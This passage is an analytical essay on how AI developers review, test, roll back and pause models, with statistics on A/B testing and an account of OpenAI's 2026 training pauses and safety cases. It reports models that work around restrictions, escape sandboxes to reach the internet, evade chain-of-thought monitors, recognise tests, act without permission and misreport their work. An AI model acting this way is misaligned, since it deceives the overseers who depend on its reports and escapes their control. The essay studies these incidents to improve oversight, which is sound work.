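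Senior people normally decide what to do about the results. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches the public. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that the committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) says that Anthropic can escalate high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that Google DeepMind has several review councils.

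Experienced staff then use the version for ordinary work. They can notice an odd tone or habit that no test measures, but they rarely meet rare faults. Twenty people who each hold 50 conversations have only a 1% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let staff impressions block a release even when the metrics are good.

A company can also withdraw a model at this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI described taking an internal model offline to build new safeguards after the model had worked around restrictions to finish its tasks. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praised the decision but warned that repeatedly patching individual symptoms leaves the underlying tendency in place.

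A limited release gives the new version to volunteers or to a small share of users, perhaps 1%. It tests the model on real files, unreliable tools and requests that nobody anticipated, while limiting how many people a serious fault affects. But volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, so their satisfaction does not reliably predict that of other users. An A/B test avoids this problem by assigning users to versions at random. It can detect small changes in an average, but only for things the company measures. If the results are good, the company gives the version to more users in steps, watching for rare harms and for effects that build up slowly.

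Outsiders often can't tell who has the authority to stop a release at these later stages, which Carlucci and colleagues criticized. A company can at least write down before each release which results would stop it and who decides. Otherwise, people who want to launch on time can explain away a bad result after seeing it.

### How many users an A/B test needs

A common rule for comparing two rates is

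$$n=\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where n is the number of users in each group, p is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference the company wants to detect. The factor of 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

Suppose 10% of replies leave users dissatisfied, and the company hopes a new version will lower this to 9.7%. With p ≈ 0.1 and δ = 0.003, the test needs 1.44/0.000009 = 160,000 users in each group, if each user contributes one reply. More replies from the same users help less than replies from new users, because someone who dislikes one answer is more likely to dislike the next.

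A limited release is too small to detect such a change in most products. If 1% of users get the new version, the company needs about 80,000 users in that group, and so about 8 million in total. The 80,000 is half what each group would need in an even split, because the comparison group is so large.

Rare harms require far larger groups. To detect a doubling from one harmful reply in 100,000 to two, p is 0.000015 and δ is 0.00001, so the test needs 2.4 million users per group. It would detect the increase only after about 48 people in one group had received a harmful reply, about 24 more than in the other. For severe harms, a company should investigate individual cases and stop the release if necessary, without waiting for statistical significance.

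The figure of 2.4 million also depends on identifying every harmful reply correctly. A monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 2,400 false alarms in each group, and random variation in the false alarms would hide the 20 or so extra cases it caught. A test that relied on the monitor's raw flags would need nearly 200 million users per group. Reviewing the flagged replies by hand brings that number back down, which is another reason to use a cascade of checks.

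### When the checkpoint changes every few hours

Cursor's live training loop takes about five hours per version. A company would have to enrol 64,000 users an hour to put 160,000 in each of two groups in that time. With 10,000 users per group, the smallest change it could reliably detect from a starting rate of 10% would be 1.2 percentage points.

Small losses can therefore accumulate unnoticed. If each version makes another 0.1% of replies unsatisfactory, 24 versions raise the rate from 10% to 12.4% in five days. Detecting the loss from one version would take more than 1.4 million users per group, but detecting the whole rise takes only about 2,800 per group if the company has kept some users on the version from five days earlier.

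Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A company that tests 144 versions in a month at the 5% level can expect about seven false results even if none of the versions changes anything, and half of those results will look like improvements. If the company checks each test ten times while it runs and stops as soon as the result seems significant, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 19%.

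One workable compromise is to test every checkpoint automatically and fully review one checkpoint a week. The company could then limit how far later checkpoints move from the last one it reviewed, measured by KL divergence and by their answers to a fixed set of safety prompts. This would stop a series of minor updates from gradually replacing the model that people had approved, though a small but harmful change could still get through.

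### What a rollback leaves behind

Rollback means restoring an earlier version. The GPT-4o rollback took OpenAI about a day, and a company that keeps the old version running can switch back faster. A rollback changes only what the model does afterward.

After a company restores an earlier model, the faulty version's rollouts and users' ratings of them remain in storage. If users liked the fault, the next update can teach it to the restored model by training on that data. The company also has to check any reward model trained on those ratings.

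In a live loop, restoring a checkpoint from three days ago discards about 14 updates, including the useful ones. Engineers can't simply remove the bad data and repeat those updates, because later versions of the policy produced the remaining rollouts, which are therefore off-policy for the restored checkpoint. The model has to relearn some of what it lost from new sessions.

Other models may also have learned from the faulty one, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI now recommends that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, so that they can remove its effects. This requires a record of which checkpoint wrote each example and which one graded it. Keeping that record from the beginning is much easier than reconstructing it after an incident.

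Withdrawing a version does not undo what users have already done because of its answers. Someone may have merged insecure code, sent an angry message or stopped taking a medicine. The company can warn the people affected if it still has their conversations and can identify the bad answers, but deletion and privacy rules may prevent this.

### Safety cases for training runs

These limits make it more important to stop a bad version early, if possible during training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for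 frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

A safety case has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, which a list of test results doesn't do. For example, the claim that a model can't reach the internet might depend on three other claims: the sandbox has no open route, strong models have tried and failed to find one, and monitors would catch an attempt in time. If engineers discover an open route, everyone can see which claim has failed and whether the other two are enough.

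卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary of the guidelines, describes the evidence OpenAI wants on alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, agents and people review the training data, repair faulty environments and adjust graders so that the model gains nothing from reward hacking. Developers also track whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behaviour, and The Indian Express adds that there should be a threshold for this that blocks further progress. For containment, developers repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, using checkpoints from frontier runs, and keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. For monitoring, they show that the monitoring system catches known kinds of misbehaviour.

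Another team member then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the safety case and separately estimating the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

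The written dissent addresses a weakness OpenAI has had. Months before the July attack on Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the releases on time. A formal dissent would have required an answer and left a record, but the same executives could still have overruled it.

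Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a run than a majority vote would. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one will spot it 88% of the time, but a majority will do so only half the time. Real reviewers are less independent because they read the same documents and work for the same company. They may therefore miss the same things, as a panel of similar reward models may.

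The guidelines also recommend that a run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by its deadline. The company should have a plan to pause every affected run immediately if a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate a safety case. Developers should also be able to roll a run back.

After a serious incident, researchers look for the root cause by repeating parts of the training with one element removed, or by sampling the model again to see how often the behaviour recurs. OpenAI didn't report retraining this way for GPT-4o or the goblins. Employees can ask to see the original transcripts, and the company notifies affected outsiders as soon as possible and eventually publishes its findings. OpenAI has also introduced a faster route for disclosure, in which any employee can flag a suspected incident. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety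 Incidents, Says Report* gives a deadline of six business days for publishing clear cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, though complex cases can take longer.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers know in advance what loads to test a wing against, but AI developers don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. The next model may pass sandbox tests that the previous one failed.

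thezvi thinks that the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but that even then they wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He objects that the vetoes belong to people at one level of management, and would ideally extend them to the board and technical staff. He also worries about listing risks one by one, since an argument that answers every listed risk can still miss one that nobody listed.

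His most practical suggestion is to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. If containment stops 99% of escape attempts, a developer who counts only successful escapes records one incident for every 100 attempts. A developer who also counts failed attempts would learn much earlier that training is making escape attempts more common.

The guidelines apply only to RL training, as The Indian Express notes, so a company still needs a separate decision about releasing the finished model. OpenAI has put at least part of them into practice. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case before Control Room, the company's system for stopping such jobs, authorizes it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of Control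 Room or said how often the system has stopped jobs, rightly or by mistake.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI halted training twice in 2026. After the July attack, it paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, and assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. On 7 August, it concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Critical models need safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release them. OpenAI therefore paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

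OpenAI also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

The second pause followed the September incident in which a model in training reached the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitors caught this quickly, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

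OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape sandboxes, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they should have been isolated from. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training without internet access on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups hadn't verified the repairs.

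### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. In an interview that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that compared with GPT-6 Astra, it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and more often went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

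The cancellation is a better example of a working release process than the pauses, because internal tests found the problem before the public got the model. It was also an easier decision than some, because OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons not to release an assistant that misreports its work. Altman called it a normal decision, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that users loved but its safety staff distrusted, as was the case to a lesser degree with GPT-4o.

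OpenAI hopes to run further RL on the same base model. This should remove the fault if the last RL run caused it. The fault could return if it came from the base model or from graders that the new run also uses.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reviews OpenAI's own tests, which rated the new model about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a fault similar to one in GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests and in some cases was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. In the tests, it was also less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI partly fixed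 this by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses.

OpenAI therefore does not block a release over every decline, and no developer could realistically do so. But its descriptions of the two versions include no common score for honesty, so outsiders can't tell how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1 or where OpenAI set the limit for blocking a release. thezvi argues that similar scores may even mean that its models' behavior is getting worse, because a model that recognizes tests more often can behave better in them than it does elsewhere.

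A company that holds back alone can also lose customers to its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes OpenAI's proposal that all laboratories show they have adequate safeguards before they pass agreed levels of capability. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the level at which it would apply or what a developer would have to show.

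### Legal duties after release

The European Union and California both impose duties that continue after release, though neither requires a regulator to approve each new version. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep assessing serious risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

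OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with both laws. It mainly covers released models, but also some internal use where a model might get around human oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. For live training, this requirement matters more than the six-month review, because a model that changed every five hours would go through nearly 900 versions in six months.
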